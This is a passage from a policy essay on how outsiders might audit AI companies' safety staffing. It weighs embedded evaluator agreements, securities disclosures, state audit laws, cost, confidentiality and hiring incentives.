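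METR's team may also be too small for its existing job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He is probably right about a full review of the company's risks. Sixty interviews about how staff spend their time would be a much smaller task but would still take METR's researchers away from work that few others can do.

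OpenAI's arrangements are less suitable. In November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and discussions with staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, says Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

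An auditor on these terms couldn't draw a random sample of safety staff, because OpenAI would have chosen who was available. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If ten supposed safety researchers told Apollo that they spent their time training models, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other records to report that. It could at least say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

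OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. The agreements are also too short to check a yearly average except from records. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. thezvi adds that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A promise about staffing would be one of those commitments.

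Before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that all developers allow private staff interviews, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. A staffing audit would need all of these. An accounting firm could do most of the audit, because only classifying the harder cases would require much knowledge of machine learning.

The choice of firm would matter. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work, but Tom's Guide reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Companies have long paid their financial auditors, so payment alone needn't disqualify a firm, but a large commercial partnership gives it much more to lose from an unwelcome finding.

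### Securities filings and legal audits

Securities filings are a good source for a company's total headcount but so far not for its number of safety staff. Anthropic's prospectus gave its overall headcount, and US rules require listed companies to report how many people they employ if the number is material. They must also disclose any material staffing measures that management uses to run the business. If Anthropic's executives started using a safety staffing target to manage the company, its lawyers might decide that it had to disclose the target. Until then, campaigners could ask for the number of safety staff through a shareholder proposal. Investors have usually had to hold shares for at least a year before filing one, so a proposal at Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, is unlikely before late 2027.

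Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028. A legal audit normally checks whether a company has done what the law or its own published policies require, so an auditor would have no reason to count safety staff unless one of these mentions them. A campaign could therefore ask companies to put the staffing definition and the latest figure in their published safety frameworks before the audits begin. Curi reports that OpenAI gave last-minute support to a California bill on independent auditing. Amodei's five principles for federal legislation include auditing and embedded evaluators, but not staffing.

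Legal requirements can also produce documents that exist mainly to satisfy the law. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy, and suspects that a company could easily game a required risk report. A staff count is simpler than a risk report, but a company might still define safety staff differently for Illinois and for its website, so the demand should require the same definition in both.

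Governments may get the numbers before any of these audits happen. California has sued OpenAI, and its attorney general accuses the company of putting growth ahead of safety. Staffing records would be relevant, and the state could ask for them as evidence. The Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an investigation of the industry, can also demand documents. Neither would necessarily publish what it received. Outsiders could use the Australian regulator's figures about X only because the regulator released them.

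### Cost, confidentiality and hiring incentives

A company with revenue in the tens of billions could afford to classify thousands of employees, though it might object that the work would waste time it could spend on safety. At Anthropic's size of about 5,300 people, spending ten minutes on each employee every quarter would take roughly 3,500 hours a year, or about two people working full time. The company would also have to pay the auditor. Nursing homes have far less money and submit daily records for every nurse and aide. The cost would be harder to justify at a start-up with 50 employees, so a demand could exempt small companies.

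Confidentiality is a stronger objection. Rivals could learn something about a company's plans from the number of people working on pre-training or on a new kind of model, and a list of security staff would help anyone who wanted to bribe or hack them. But the public needs only totals for a few broad categories, and the company could publish them six months late. Only the auditor would see names. US nursing homes disclose much more, since Medicare publishes daily hours for individual workers. Rivals can already learn a good deal from AI companies' job adverts and their employees' LinkedIn profiles, although they would learn more from a full set of verified totals.

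Supporters of safety research worry about hiring incentives, as companies do. The nursing homes in California and Ohio show what can happen when a rule counts every worker equally. Reporting the seniority of safety staff, or their share of pay, would make it easier to see whether a company was filling its quota with inexperienced people. It wouldn't stop a company from hiring safety experts away from the organisations that scrutinise it. According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI hired Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, and Jasmine Wang, who had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. They may well have done more good at OpenAI. But if OpenAI hired all six of Apollo's embedded assessors, its share of safety staff would rise and outsiders would know less about the company.

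A campaign could reduce these problems by asking for disclosure first and a minimum later, if at all. A fixed minimum gives companies just below it a strong reason to relabel other staff as safety staff, as the InnoCom tax threshold gave companies a reason to relabel other spending as research. Disclosure alone puts less pressure on a company that doesn't mind looking bad, and xAI didn't answer Olson's questions about its safety staff. Two or three years of audited figures from companies that do mind would show what level is realistic, and a campaign could then ask each company not to let its share of safety staff fall without explaining why.
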